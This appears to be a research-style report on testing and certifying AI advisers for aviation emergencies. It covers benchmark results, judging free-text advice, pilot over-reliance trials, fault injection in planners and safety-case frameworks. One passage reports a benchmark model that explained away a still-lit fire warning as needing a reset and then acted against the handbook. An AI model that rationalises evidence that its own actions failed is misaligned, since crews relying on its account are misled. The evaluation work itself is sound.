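*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on which kind of adviser real models resemble. It tested 12 language models on 73 emergencies in two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. The emergencies included engine failures, fires, electrical faults and landing gear that would not extend.

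Each model played the pilot who manages the aircraft's systems while a captain flies. It could read instruments and set switches in a simulated cockpit, and the simulator updated the aircraft's state by fixed rules. The models acted instead of advising, but the test still shows whether they would choose the right steps. A run succeeded only if the model reached every goal in the handbook procedure and broke none of the task's safety rules. Every model attempted each emergency three times at a temperature of 0.2.

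| Model | Runs that succeeded | Tasks with three successes out of three | Runs without a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 20.5% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (lowest of the 12) | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

GPT-5.6-sol succeeded three times in a row on 53.4% of tasks. This figure would be about 38% if the model had the same 72.6% chance of success on every task, and 72.6% if it always repeated its first result. Its performance was therefore partly consistent and partly erratic. Across all the models, 30.6% of model-task pairs produced both successes and failures.

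Two-thirds of the failed runs achieved the most important goals but left something else undone. The omissions were often inconsistent from run to run. When GPT-5.6-sol left out a required step, it carried out that step in another run of the same task 88% of the time. Across the 12 models, this share ranged from 44% to 89%.

Other errors were consistent, and different models made them for the same reason. In an engine fire on the Piper, the handbook tells the crew to open the cowl flap, which lets air out of the engine compartment. Three models closed it, in 29 failed runs in total, reasoning that less air would starve the fire. In an electrical fire on the Cessna, four models opened the cabin vents to clear the smoke while the fire warning was still on, which the handbook forbids. Yuan and colleagues found such shared reasons in four types of emergency, covering 20 tasks. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded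 in 40% of runs on these tasks and 80% of runs on a comparable group of tasks. A vote among models from several companies could therefore still choose the wrong action.

Better models may not make fewer errors that come with a stated reason. Yuan and colleagues examined every failed run of four models that showed their reasoning. From the least to the most successful model, there were 526, 241, 109 and 114 errors without a stated reason, while the number with one stayed between 117 and 164. A pilot might notice a step missing from a list, but a wrong step with a sensible explanation is harder to reject.

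Models also explained away evidence that their own actions had not worked. In one electrical fire, a model left the standby battery on, so the fire never went out. The warning light was still lit each time the model checked. The model reasoned that the light might need a reset, then opened the vents and restored electrical power.

The test gave the models no emergency checklists, so they had to rely on memory, whereas a real adviser could consult the handbook. The handbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training. The 73 tasks are variations on 12 procedures, so they are less informative than 73 independent scenarios.

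Other aviation tests cover less of an adviser's job. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) contains 300 multiple-choice questions about regulations, airport ground operations and general aviation knowledge, and its results are intended for uses that are not safety-critical. *PilotBench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict an aircraft's flight path while respecting safety limits.

### Scoring free-text advice

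Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing it. Yuan and colleagues had their models set switches, so a program could check the result and score it by rule. They tested the scoring rules for each task by running two simple programs. One did nothing and had to score 0, while the other followed the handbook and had to score 1 without breaking a safety rule. These checks detect a task that is impossible or too easy, but not a rule that rejects a safe alternative missing from the handbook.

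Rules are harder to apply to a paragraph. A program that searches for airport names would count "avoid airport A" as a vote for airport A. Captains would read the sentence correctly, but 300 scenarios with five runs each produce 1,500 answers, which would take 500 hours to review at 20 minutes each. They could instead spend 20 minutes per scenario listing the acceptable airports before anyone runs the adviser, which would take 100 hours and prevent a fluent explanation from swaying their choices. They would still have to read some answers in full, because an adviser can name a good airport but give a dangerous reason or instruction with it.

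Many developers use a second language model as the judge because it is cheap and fast. Its errors matter most when bad advice is rare. If *p* is the true share of bad answers, then

share rejected = *p* × (share of bad answers caught) + (1 − *p*) × (share of good answers rejected).

A judge that rejects 90% of bad answers and 2% of good ones would reject 2.88% of the answers from an adviser with a true error rate of 1%. Testers can calculate the 1% from the 2.88%, but only if they know the judge's error rates precisely. If they believe that it rejects 2.5% of good answers instead of 2%, they will calculate an error rate of 0.43%. To measure the 2% to within about 0.2 percentage points, they need about 4,900 good answers that experts have checked.

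The judge may also share the adviser's errors. Since three models closed the cowl flap during an engine fire, a fourth might well rate that action as correct. Giving the judge the handbook's text should help, because it then has to compare the adviser's answer with that text instead of relying on its training.

Experts can review the answers that the judge rejects and a random sample of those it accepts. In 10,000 answers with 100 bad ones, the judge above would reject 90 bad answers and 198 good ones, and experts could review all 288. The 9,712 accepted answers would still include 10 bad ones. If the experts also read a random 1,000 accepted answers, they would find about one bad answer on average, and often none.

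### New versions of the model

A company that offers a language model over the internet can replace it at any time, and the adviser's earlier test results then describe a different system. A newer version may be worse at some tasks. In the simulated cockpit, GLM-5.2 succeeded less often overall than GLM-5.1, and the changes on particular procedures were much larger. Success fell from 92% to 36% on engine failure and shutdown in the Piper, and rose from 8% to 50% on emergency landings without power in the Cessna.

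Testers should run the old and new versions of an adviser on the same scenarios and examine every scenario where the result changed. Two versions that each fail 10 of 1,000 scenarios have the same failure rate, but if the failures don't overlap, the new version fails 10 scenarios that the old one passed. If an adviser's answers vary between runs, testers need to run each scenario several times to tell a real change from random variation.

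Developers can avoid unannounced changes to the model by keeping their own copy. Airbus, for instance, can run models on its own premises under its agreement with Mistral. Developers also need to hold the rest of the system constant, including the system prompt, the sampling temperature, the software that runs the model and any documents it can search.

Zietsman compares this with DO-330, the standard for software tools that engineers use during certification. An unchanged tool in an unchanged setting keeps its qualification. If only the setting changes, the applicant must show that the new setting is equivalent to the old one. If the tool changes, the applicant must analyze which earlier evidence still holds and then requalify the tool. Zietsman similarly suggests that developers re-evaluate a system that searches documents when the documents have changed by more than a stated amount.

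### Restricting the model to manuals or fixed answers

Developers can constrain the model's answers with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages in the aircraft's manuals and the model writes its answer from them. This should help with errors like the closed cowl flap, where general knowledge conflicts with the handbook. It may help less with erratic omissions, since the models often left out steps they had carried out in other runs.

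Retrieval also adds errors. The search may return the procedure for another aircraft or an old edition of the right procedure, and the model may misapply a correct passage. If the search finds the right passage 98% of the time and the model then uses it correctly 99% of the time, the answer is right about 97% of the time. Testers should measure the two stages separately, because a better model cannot fix a search that misses the right passage.

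In a stricter design, the crew type their question, the model selects a checklist, and the display shows the approved text word for word. The model cannot add or omit steps, but it can still select the wrong checklist.

For diversions, developers could limit the output to "no recommendation" or the code of an airport that has passed the runway filter. The software enforces this by setting the probability of every other token to zero. Testers can then count votes and compare each answer with the captains' list without interpreting prose. The model can no longer generate an explanation of its choice, but the display can show the runway length, forecast and fuel at landing from verified data.

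The crew's question is still free text, so testers have to check that rewording it does not change the answer. They can use metamorphic tests, running each scenario with "right engine failed", "lost number two" and a misspelled version, and requiring the same airport each time. Some questions are too vague for a single answer. A crew who type only "smoke" might have an electrical fire or an engine fire, which need different checklists, so the adviser should ask where the smoke is coming from or show both checklist titles and let the crew choose.

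## Testing the advice together with the pilot or program that receives it

A crew given a ranked list of airports may choose the first one, compare them all or ignore the list. Tests of the advice alone therefore do not show where the aircraft will land. Testers also have to measure what the crew decide after seeing the advice.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Suppose crews face 1,000 diversions, and the program's first choice is acceptable in 950 of them. The table shows the number of good decisions, using illustrative figures.

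| Who decides | Program's choice acceptable (950 cases) | Program's choice unacceptable (50 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Crews alone | 885 | 45 | 930 |
| Crews with the program | 918 | 8 | 926 |
| Best possible combination | 950 | 45 | 995 |

The program is better than the crews, yet crews who use it make four fewer good decisions than they would have made alone. In the 50 cases where the program is wrong, over-reliance leads them to get 37 decisions wrong that they would have got right alone. In another 32 cases, they reject an acceptable airport and choose a bad one. The total doesn't show either problem, so testers should report the two columns separately. The hazard-rate calculation requires the second column because it uses the share of wrong advice that crews follow.

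### How good advice can lead to worse decisions

One cause is anchoring on the first suggestion. Without advice, a pilot starts from the situation and works towards an airport, but a pilot given a recommendation may start from the recommended airport and look for objections to it. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) calls this second approach backward reasoning. If the display leaves out the decisive objection, the pilot may never think of it.

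Over-reliance can lead to under-reliance. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues describe how people expect too much of a system, then stop relying on it when it disappoints them. The FAA advises designers to avoid words such as "assistant" and "teaming" because they can mislead pilots about what the equipment can do.

The FAA also warns that pilots who routinely use automation may not get enough practice to manage without it. A crew who have relied on a program to rank airports for years may be slow to do it themselves when it fails. Using the program can also add to the crew's workload when they are busiest. One pilot in Zhang and colleagues' study expected to question the computer, decide independently and try to use all the information, and thought this could take "ages".

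### What a trial needs

Testers should put qualified pilots in a simulator and have some of them face the same situations without the advice. They plant errors in the advice at a known rate. For each decision, they record whether the pilot accepted the advice, how long the decision took and how the flight would probably have ended.

A medical experiment shows how to control the AI's errors in a test. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 clinicians worked through 12 time-critical cases. Three cases came without AI support, three with AI that organised the information, and six with AI that also made recommendations. The researchers simulated the AI, so they could give each clinician exactly nine correct recommendations and three incorrect ones. They warned the clinicians that the system could make mistakes but did not say how often.

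An error rate of 25% is useful for an experiment but far too high for an aircraft. Pilots will probably keep checking the advice after catching two errors, but may stop after 300 good suggestions in a row. A trial with frequent errors may therefore underestimate how often crews will accept a rare one. Testers can reduce this problem by starting with good advice and planting a single error late in the session.

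Testers can also use fewer pilots by asking each one to choose an airport before seeing the advice, so that every pilot serves as their own comparison. But this changes what the trial measures. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied less on bad advice when they had to decide first, so the trial would make a program that normally shows its list immediately look safer than it is.

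### Why rare errors need many pilots

Suppose the program is wrong once in 1,000 suggestions and each simulator session contains ten suggestions. Without planted errors, testers would see one error in every 100 sessions. If pilots accept about 30% of errors, estimating that figure to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes

1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.1² ≈ 81 errors,

or 8,100 sessions. With one planted error per session, 81 sessions are enough, each with a different pilot. Planting ten errors per session would not reduce the number to eight pilots, because decisions by the same pilot are not independent.

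Comparing two displays takes even more pilots. Suppose a new display cuts the acceptance of bad advice from 30% to 15%. Testers would need about 118 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. Zhang and colleagues paid each pilot €150 for a 90-minute session. At that rate, 236 pilots would cost about €35,000 in fees alone, and airline pilots are hard to recruit.

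### A diversion recommendation with a hidden flaw

Zhang and colleagues' trial is very close to the diversion example. They recruited 32 professional pilots, nearly all first officers, with a median of 2,500 flight hours. Each flew an Airbus A320 simulator alone, with a tablet that showed nearby airports in a table. The researchers compared four versions of the tablet, with eight pilots for each:

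- a plain table of airports, with no AI support
- the table with up to three recommended airports after an emergency
- continuous support, which marked possible problems at each airport in yellow or red, before and during the emergency, but recommended nothing
- continuous support in normal flight, followed by recommendations in the emergency

A hand-tuned formula produced the recommendations. The trial therefore measured how pilots respond to advice, whatever kind of software produces it.

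In the first scenario, an engine failure, the software gave a good recommendation to establish trust. In the third, its recommendation was flawed. The destination, Hamburg, closed because of a power cut, and the software recommended Hanover, Hamburg's usual alternate. Many other aircraft would also be heading there, but the software did not consider traffic. If pilots asked about traffic, the researchers told them that Hanover was running out of capacity.

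| What the pilots had | Chose Hanover | Chose Berlin | Chose another airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Recommendations | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Continuous support | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Pilots were six times as likely to choose Hanover with recommendations as with the plain table. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.92 to 39.18, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A one-sided test gave a probability of 0.02 for a difference at least this large by chance. That is below the usual limit of 0.05, but the researchers made three comparisons, and a standard correction would lower the limit to about 0.017. The result is a good reason to run a larger trial before using any estimate of the effect in a safety assessment.

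Only two pilots in the recommendation group thought of the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside and looked for their own options. Continuous support could also bias pilots. It marked the slightly wet runway at Berlin in red, and several pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runway safe. A function that only highlights data can therefore influence a decision, so it also needs to be tested together with pilots.

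In the second scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and Europe, and the software recommended Casablanca. Four pilots in an earlier focus group had preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife, so the researchers expected disagreement. In the trial, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight without AI support. Casablanca was about ten minutes closer, and that mattered more once pilots had to decide under pressure. Testers who used the focus group's answers as the test oracle would have marked nearly every pilot wrong.

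Recommendations did not reliably save time either. After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds sooner than those with the plain table, and pilots with continuous support about 99 seconds sooner. In the medical emergency, pilots with recommendations alone were no faster than those with the plain table. Pilots with both kinds of support were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though this difference was only weakly significant. They were probably faster because many had already picked Casablanca in case something urgent happened. When interviewed, 30 of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was a quick overview of the information, which the plain table also gave.

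### What explanations do to checking

Developers often add explanations so that pilots can spot bad advice. Sadler and colleagues tested the effect on 12 airline pilots at NASA. Each pilot acted as a ground operator and had to divert six aircraft under time pressure in each of six scenarios. A planner recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft, in one of three ways:

- the recommendation alone
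- the recommendation with the chance of landing at the first attempt, such as 55%
- the same, with reasons for that figure

Pilots checked the weather broadcast or approach chart behind a bare recommendation 62% to 65% of the time, compared with 28% to 44% when the recommendation came with either kind of explanation. Adding reasons to the percentage made little further difference. Pilots kept looking for other airports when the percentage was low, so they were using it to decide where to focus their effort.

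Saving effort is useful if the advice is right. In this trial it always was, in the sense that the planner had found no better option, so Sadler and colleagues could not measure how often pilots accepted wrong advice. If checking were the only way to find an error and always found it, pilots would miss 35% to 38% of errors with the bare recommendation and 56% to 72% with an explanation. Explanations had no statistically significant effect on how often pilots followed the recommendation.

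*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested deliberately wrong AI suggestions outside aviation, on people judging tutoring sessions. Participants made more wrong decisions with a wrong suggestion than with no AI, whether the suggestion came as a bare label, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. When the wrong suggestion was a bare label, experienced tutors made the wrong decision in 66% of cases and lay participants in 76%. With written reasoning alone, the difference between the two groups was not significant. Expertise reduced errors somewhat, but much less than a safety assessment would need.

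Zhang and colleagues' trial suggests why explanations may fail. The coloured marks on the tablet also explained the recommendations by showing which criteria each airport met, but they could not show that the calculation left out traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the software ignored anything not in the table, and six of eight still chose Hanover. Pilots mostly asked what the figures covered, for example whether the fuel at the destination included the final reserve, and few asked how the algorithm worked. A short list of what the program leaves out might help them more than reasons for its choice, but that would need testing with planted errors.

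### The Intelligent Pilot Advisory System and other cockpit trials

DLR has spent several years on the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System, a research program that rates alternate airports. It groups the reasons for its ratings under six headings, such as runway, wind and visibility, and pilots can open the details of each rating. Ternus (2024) extended it to normal flight in *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*, partly because pilots who see a system only in emergencies cannot learn when to trust it.

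Ternus tested the new version with 18 pilots in an A320 simulator and gave one group more explanation than the other. The groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly, but in the second session the pilots given more explanation were more likely to feel that they had enough information to judge how far to trust the system. *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026) draws the same conclusion from comparing two versions of the display. Helping pilots judge how far to trust the system is a better aim than simply raising their trust, but how well informed they feel does not measure how much bad advice they fail to catch.

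González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *DLR Project NICo*, used more realistic conditions. Seven two-pilot crews flew a full-motion A320 simulator in which the flaps jammed shortly after take-off. Their tablets ranked airports by distance, fuel on arrival, spare runway and crosswind. The pilots liked the ranking, and the 12 who completed the workload questionnaire rated their workload at an average of 7.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. The study had no comparison group without tablets, so it is unclear whether the ranking kept the workload low or the scenario was easy.

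Two newer projects have tested cockpit assistants with pilots. According to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, 21 commercial pilots tried AIR-DA in a simulator in September and October 2025, and the researchers were still evaluating the data. Stanford University (2026) describes an iPad program that searches manuals and checklists when a warning light comes on. Its developers tried it in a simulator and in a Learjet 25, and say it returns guidance within seconds. To show a benefit, they would also have to measure how often pilots take the right action, including when the search returns the wrong page.

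### A wrong answer that confirmed a wrong belief

*A Pilot Study*, by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, compared two assistants in simulated take-offs from Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado. The 23 volunteers flew a heavily loaded Beech G36, a light aircraft, on a very hot day. One group could question a chat assistant that was built on Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 language model, and could search the aircraft's manuals. The other group had LISA, a program that compares the aircraft's state with past accidents and gives short warnings without being asked.

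In the first scenario, the engine was not giving full power. The safe choice was to abandon the take-off, which 80% of pilots with LISA did, compared with none of those with the chat assistant. In the second scenario, the aircraft worked properly, but pilots had to choose the right runway, flap setting and climb speed. All the pilots with LISA cleared the mountains, but only 36% of those with the chat assistant did.

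Nine of the 11 pilots in the chat group did not use the assistant in the second scenario. The other two asked about flaps. Many training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly down, and most of the pilots assumed the G36 did too, but its handbook requires flaps up in these conditions. The assistant's answer matched this mistaken assumption, and both pilots crashed. An unsure pilot who asks a question has begun to check, and a wrong answer can stop them from checking further.

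The trial does not show how many crashes the chat assistant caused, because no group flew without an assistant. At least five of the nine pilots who didn't ask the chat assistant anything also failed to clear the mountains. The trial also does not show how pilots would respond to a wrong warning from LISA. Arnold and colleagues built the scenarios from real accidents, which suits a program that compares flights with accident reports. Today's language models are much better than Claude 3 Opus and might well get the flap setting right, but a lower error rate would not make the remaining errors easier for a pilot to notice.

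### When a program receives the advice

An automatic planner does not get tired or lose practice, and it handles a suggestion exactly as its designers specified. The designers can let it use soft advice in three ways.

| The planner treats the suggestion as | What it does | What a wrong suggestion can do |
|---|---|---|
| A cost | Adds the model's estimate to its own costs and picks the lowest total | Make a poor plan look cheap |
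| A candidate plan | Compares the suggested plan with its own plans | Win if the planner's own costs miss the flaw |
| A constraint | Considers only plans that fit the suggestion | Rule out the safest plan, or every plan |

Suppose a drone must divert to one of two landing sites. A learned model estimates the chance that fog will close each site, and the planner calculates

cost = flying time in minutes + 40 × chance of fog.

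Site A is 10 minutes away with a 30% chance of fog, so its total is 10 + 12 = 22 minutes. Site B is 16 minutes away with a 5% chance, so its total is 16 + 2 = 18, and the planner chooses B because its total is lower. If the model underestimates the chance of fog at A by more than 10 percentage points, the planner chooses A instead. Designers can limit the harm from over-reliance on the model by capping the fog term. With a cap of 5 minutes, the model could never cause the planner to choose a site more than 5 minutes farther away than the nearest one. But the cap can also make the planner rely too little on the model. In this example, the planner would choose A even when the model is right, because A's total would be 15 and B's would be 18.

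Advice is safer as a suggested plan than as a constraint if the planner checks the suggestion as it checks its own plans. However, some planners start from the suggestion and improve it in small steps, so if the suggestion is bad, they may return the best route near it and miss a better one elsewhere. If the advice is a constraint, the planner needs a rule for dropping it when no safe plan satisfies it.

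Some driverless-car designs already work this way, with a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) advising a faster planner. In DriveVLM-Dual, published in 2024 by researchers at Tsinghua University and the carmaker Li Auto, the model describes the scene and proposes a rough path, which a conventional driving system refines at a higher rate. In Senna, another 2024 design, the model passes on a decision, such as slowing down while going straight, and a second neural network turns it into a path. In a design like Senna, the second network learns in training how much weight to give the advice, so engineers can determine that weight only by changing the advice and observing the path.

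A wrong suggestion can also last longer than the mistake that caused it. If the model needs two seconds to produce advice and the planner runs ten times a second, the planner uses each suggestion about 20 times. A car at 72 kilometres per hour travels 40 metres in that time. Its new position changes what the cameras record, so one mistake can affect the next suggestion.

### Planting faults in the suggestions

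Testers can examine how advice affects the planner by fault injection, which means deliberately corrupting the advice before the planner receives it. They run each simulated scenario several times with the same weather, traffic and random seed, changing only the advice. The corrupted versions should include advice that is wrong, late, missing, frozen at an old value or switching rapidly between two options. Testers then compare outcomes, such as fuel remaining at landing or the smallest distance to another vehicle.

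Suppose they run the drone planner through 10,000 diversions in each of three conditions:

| Suggestion | Bad landings |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Correct | 20 |
| Wrong | 600 |

If the model is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, the expected number of bad landings is 20(1 − *e*) + 600*e*. This equals 40 when *e* = 20/580, or about 3.4%. A model that is wrong more often makes the drone less safe than it would be with no model. As in tests of a monitor, the planted errors have to resemble the model's own, including in how often they occur in difficult conditions.

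Simulation takes little enough computing that testers can use a search program to find the most harmful suggestions, as in adaptive stress testing, instead of imitating the model's errors. If engineers can also prove that the planner stays safe with any suggestion, the model's accuracy affects only the quality of the plan. No comparable test exists for crews, because testers cannot put a pilot through 10,000 emergencies.

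### How much credit a crew deserves

EASA says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants the person to have a clear and workable role, training, and a means to override the system and recover. It also tells authorities to ask whether that role is realistic in abnormal operations. *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (de Vos, 2026) reports on a joint paper in which two pilots' associations, the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, argue that safety depends on human control. The FAA likewise says that pilots add resilience because they manage situations that designers did not anticipate.

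The Hanover scenario supports both positions. With the plain table, seven of eight pilots avoided Hanover, and five of them cited the traffic, which the tablet did not show. This is the resilience the FAA describes. With recommendations, only two of eight avoided Hanover. An applicant would be badly wrong to assume that crews who decide well alone in tests will catch the program's errors equally well.

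An applicant should therefore take credit for crews catching wrong advice only to the extent that they do so in tests with the actual display and a realistic workload. Existing trials justify very little credit. Six of eight pilots followed the flawed recommendation, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 93% for the true rate, so a cautious applicant would still have to assume that crews follow nearly all such advice. To claim with 95% confidence that they follow no more than 10% of it, testers would need 29 pilots in a row to reject it. Two-pilot crews might do better because each pilot can question the other, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor González Cabeza and colleagues tested this. The former tested single pilots, and the latter planted no errors.

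Designers may be able to preserve more of the crew's own judgement by having the program hold back its recommendation until the crew have named an airport. One pilot in Zhang and colleagues' study compared the problem with a captain who names an airport too early, after which the first officer just agrees. Captains learn to avoid this by asking for the first officer's view first. Holding back the recommendation takes time, so it is more suitable when the crew are diverting because their destination is closed than when there is a fire.

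Acceptance rates measured before approval may also change. Pilots in a trial have used the display for only an hour or two, and they may check its advice less after several years of finding it good. Airline pilots already return to the simulator regularly for training and checks, so an airline with 2,000 pilots could plant one piece of bad advice in each pilot's session every year. This would supply far more data than any trial so far and show whether crews were becoming less careful.

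## Building a safety argument from the evidence

No single method can show that an advisory function is safe. Statistical tests cover only conditions like those sampled, and proofs cover only properties that engineers can write as formulas. Runtime monitors catch only errors their designers anticipated, and trials with pilots include only a few planted errors. Engineers therefore combine the results in a safety argument, also known as a safety case or assurance case.

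A safety argument starts with a claim, such as a limit on how often bad advice leads to a hazardous failure condition. Its developers break the claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support directly. They also list what they assume without giving evidence, for example that the airport data is up to date. Then they look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could fail. A sub-claim may be false, evidence may be unreliable, or the main claim may be false even if all the sub-claims are true.

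### A draft argument for the diversion program

Suppose the main claim is that bad lists, meaning those that put an unacceptable airport first, cause a hazardous failure condition no more than 10⁻⁷ times per flight hour. As calculated earlier, this target allows 1 bad list in 100 if an aircraft loses an engine at most once in 100,000 flight hours. The argument does not rely on crews noticing a mistake.

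| Sub-claim | Evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of an unacceptable airport is complete | Hazard assessment, review by captains | It leaves out rescue services, which matter if there is a fire |
| Crews use the list at most once in 100,000 hours | Engine failure records | Crews also use it for medical emergencies |
| At most 1 list in 100 is bad in simulation | 299 simulated diversions without a bad list | The captains who judged the lists overlooked some errors |
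| The simulated diversions represent real ones | Comparison with recorded diversions | The records include few winter nights |
| The program withholds its ranking outside the ODD | Tests of the runtime monitor | An unusual combination of inputs passes every range check |
| The installed program is the one the team tested | Version records, repeated tests on the aircraft computer | The team retrained the model after the tests |

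The fourth sub-claim is the weakest, because real engine failures are too rare to check the simulator against. In the pilot trial described earlier, Hanover was a poor choice because many other aircraft were heading there. Suppose 5% of real diversions happen while a large airport nearby is closed, and the simulator contains no other traffic. If the program puts a full airport first in half of those cases, 2.5% of its lists are bad, which is two and a half times the limit. The program would still pass all 299 trials and 3,000 more in the same simulator.

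To address this defeater, the team could add traffic to the simulator and repeat the tests, or it could exclude these situations from the ODD and have the monitor withhold the ranking whenever a nearby airport closes. The second option would change other parts of the argument too. If the monitor misses 10% of such closures, the missed ones make 0.25% of lists bad. That leaves 0.75% for all other errors, and testing to that limit takes 398 trials instead of 299. Crews would also lose the ranking on 4.5% of diversions, which the hazard assessment would have to cover.

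### AMLAS and UL 4600

Engineers can start the safety argument from a published pattern. One of the best known for learned components is Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), from the University of York. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes it as guidance for models trained offline on labelled examples, with six stages that run alongside development. In each stage, the team produces some of the evidence and the part of the argument that uses it.

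| AMLAS stage | What the team has to show | The diversion program |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which of the system's safety requirements depend on the learned component | The first airport on the list must be one where the aircraft can land safely |
| 2. Safety requirements | That measurable requirements on the model capture those safety requirements | At most 1 unacceptable first choice in 100 |
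| 3. Data | That the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | The records include enough winter nights |
| 4. Model learning | That the team had good reasons for its design choices, and that the model does well on the developers' own tests | Why the team chose a network of this size |
| 5. Verification | That the model meets its requirements on data the developers have not seen | Other engineers hold back the 299 test cases |
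| 6. Deployment | That the model still meets them in the complete system, and that the system can tolerate its errors | The installed program passes the same cases, and the monitor handles bad lists |

The model's safety requirements in AMLAS always concern its performance and robustness. For soft advice, the team must first define good performance, and AMLAS does not provide that definition. The first stage also relies on a hazard analysis of the whole system. If that analysis is based on a false assumption that crews catch most bad advice, the team can complete all six stages and still have an unsafe aircraft.

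UL 4600 is a standard for autonomous products, mainly self-driving cars, that the US safety organisation UL first published in 2020. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment but doesn't prescribe a particular design or test method. It lists hazards and common mistakes, and developers must address each one or explain why they can ignore it. Once the product is in service, developers must also monitor indicators that could show a claim in the safety case to be false. UL wrote the standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision, so it doesn't directly fit a cockpit adviser, but similar indicators would be useful for one. For example, an airline could record how often crews reject the first airport on the adviser's list, and investigate if the rate changes.

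### NASA's list of evidence

AMLAS organises the work by stage, while NASA has concentrated on what the work should produce. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, define evidence as a product of the development work together with a checkable statement about it. A test log alone would not qualify, but a log with the statement "no list in these 299 cases put an unacceptable airport first" would. Their list covers:

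- the requirements, including the intended function, the safety limits and the operating environment
- the choice of model and learning algorithm, and the model's complexity and performance
- whether the model performs as required during development, after training is complete, and after conversion into a form that can run on the aircraft
- the details that engineers need for that conversion
- the integration of the model into its component and then into the larger system
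- verification and validation of all of these

Measuring performance at three points helps engineers find where an error came from. If the diversion model passes its tests after training but fails them on the aircraft computer, the conversion is the likely cause.

The list concerns frozen networks trained on labelled examples. Agogino and colleagues say that it is not comprehensive and that they have not considered how much evidence each level of criticality requires. An applicant can use the list to find missing evidence, but not to decide when they have enough.

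### The Overarching Properties

The three Overarching Properties are an attempt to reduce approval to a few general questions. According to Holloway's *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019), they grew out of a workshop that the FAA sponsored in December 2015.

| Property | In plain words | How the diversion program could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written requirements fully and correctly capture what the people concerned need, including what safety and the regulations demand | The requirement is to put the nearest usable airport first, but crews would sensibly fly farther to a longer runway |
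| Correctness | The finished product does what the written requirements call for in all foreseeable conditions | The list includes an airport with too short a runway |
| Innocuity | Anything in the product that the requirements do not call for does no unacceptable harm | The model has learned to favour airports with a maintenance base, even in bad weather |

Intent resembles validation and Correctness resembles verification, but the group that wrote the properties avoided those terms because people tend to assume the meanings they already know instead of reading the definitions.

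If the three properties are sufficient, a product that has all of them deserves approval. Holloway calls their sufficiency an assumption that nobody has conclusively demonstrated. Separately, an applicant has to show that a particular product has the properties. The group spent most of 2017 and 2018 writing criteria for this, but case studies showed that the criteria were deficient. The group then turned to explicit arguments. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) is a guide to them.

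*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) objects that the Overarching Properties are too abstract to be a complete means of compliance. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, reply that this abstraction makes them usable for technology that existing standards do not cover. A conventional standard fixes the objectives, so the applicant and the authority only have to agree on how to meet them. With the Overarching Properties, the applicant must also propose and justify the objectives. The two positions are compatible because both imply that someone must write more specific objectives for each kind of system before an authority can judge it.

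The properties also differ from qualities such as robustness, which can come under all three. A requirement that the diversion program give the same first choice when the reported wind changes by one knot belongs to Intent, and the tests that check it belong to Correctness. Innocuity covers what happens to the aircraft when the program receives an input unlike anything in the tests.

### A runway-alignment system at level A

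Engineers from GE have tried the properties on a function with catastrophic failure conditions. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince et al., 2026), a July report for the FAA, describes a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the middle of the runway after touchdown.

The aircraft has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own neural network, which estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. A filter in front of each network rejects unusual images. The flight management system receives all three sets of estimates, calculates a correction and sends commands to the autopilot. The networks therefore advise another program and do not steer the aircraft. A person can override the autopilot in only one of the system's two versions. Paul and colleagues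 assume DAL A for both.

Their hazard analysis considers how each function could be lost or go wrong, at three levels:

| Level | No output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of steering | Incorrect steering |
| The three camera subsystems together | No correction data from any of them | Dangerously misleading correction data |
| A single network | Out-of-distribution input | Robustness failure |

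They class all four failure conditions at the upper two levels as catastrophic. At the network level, a robustness failure occurs when ordinary noise or distortion missing from the training data leads to a wrong estimate. The out-of-distribution condition occurs when the inputs change over time, for instance after someone recalibrates a camera. The filter then rejects the images, and the network produces no estimate.

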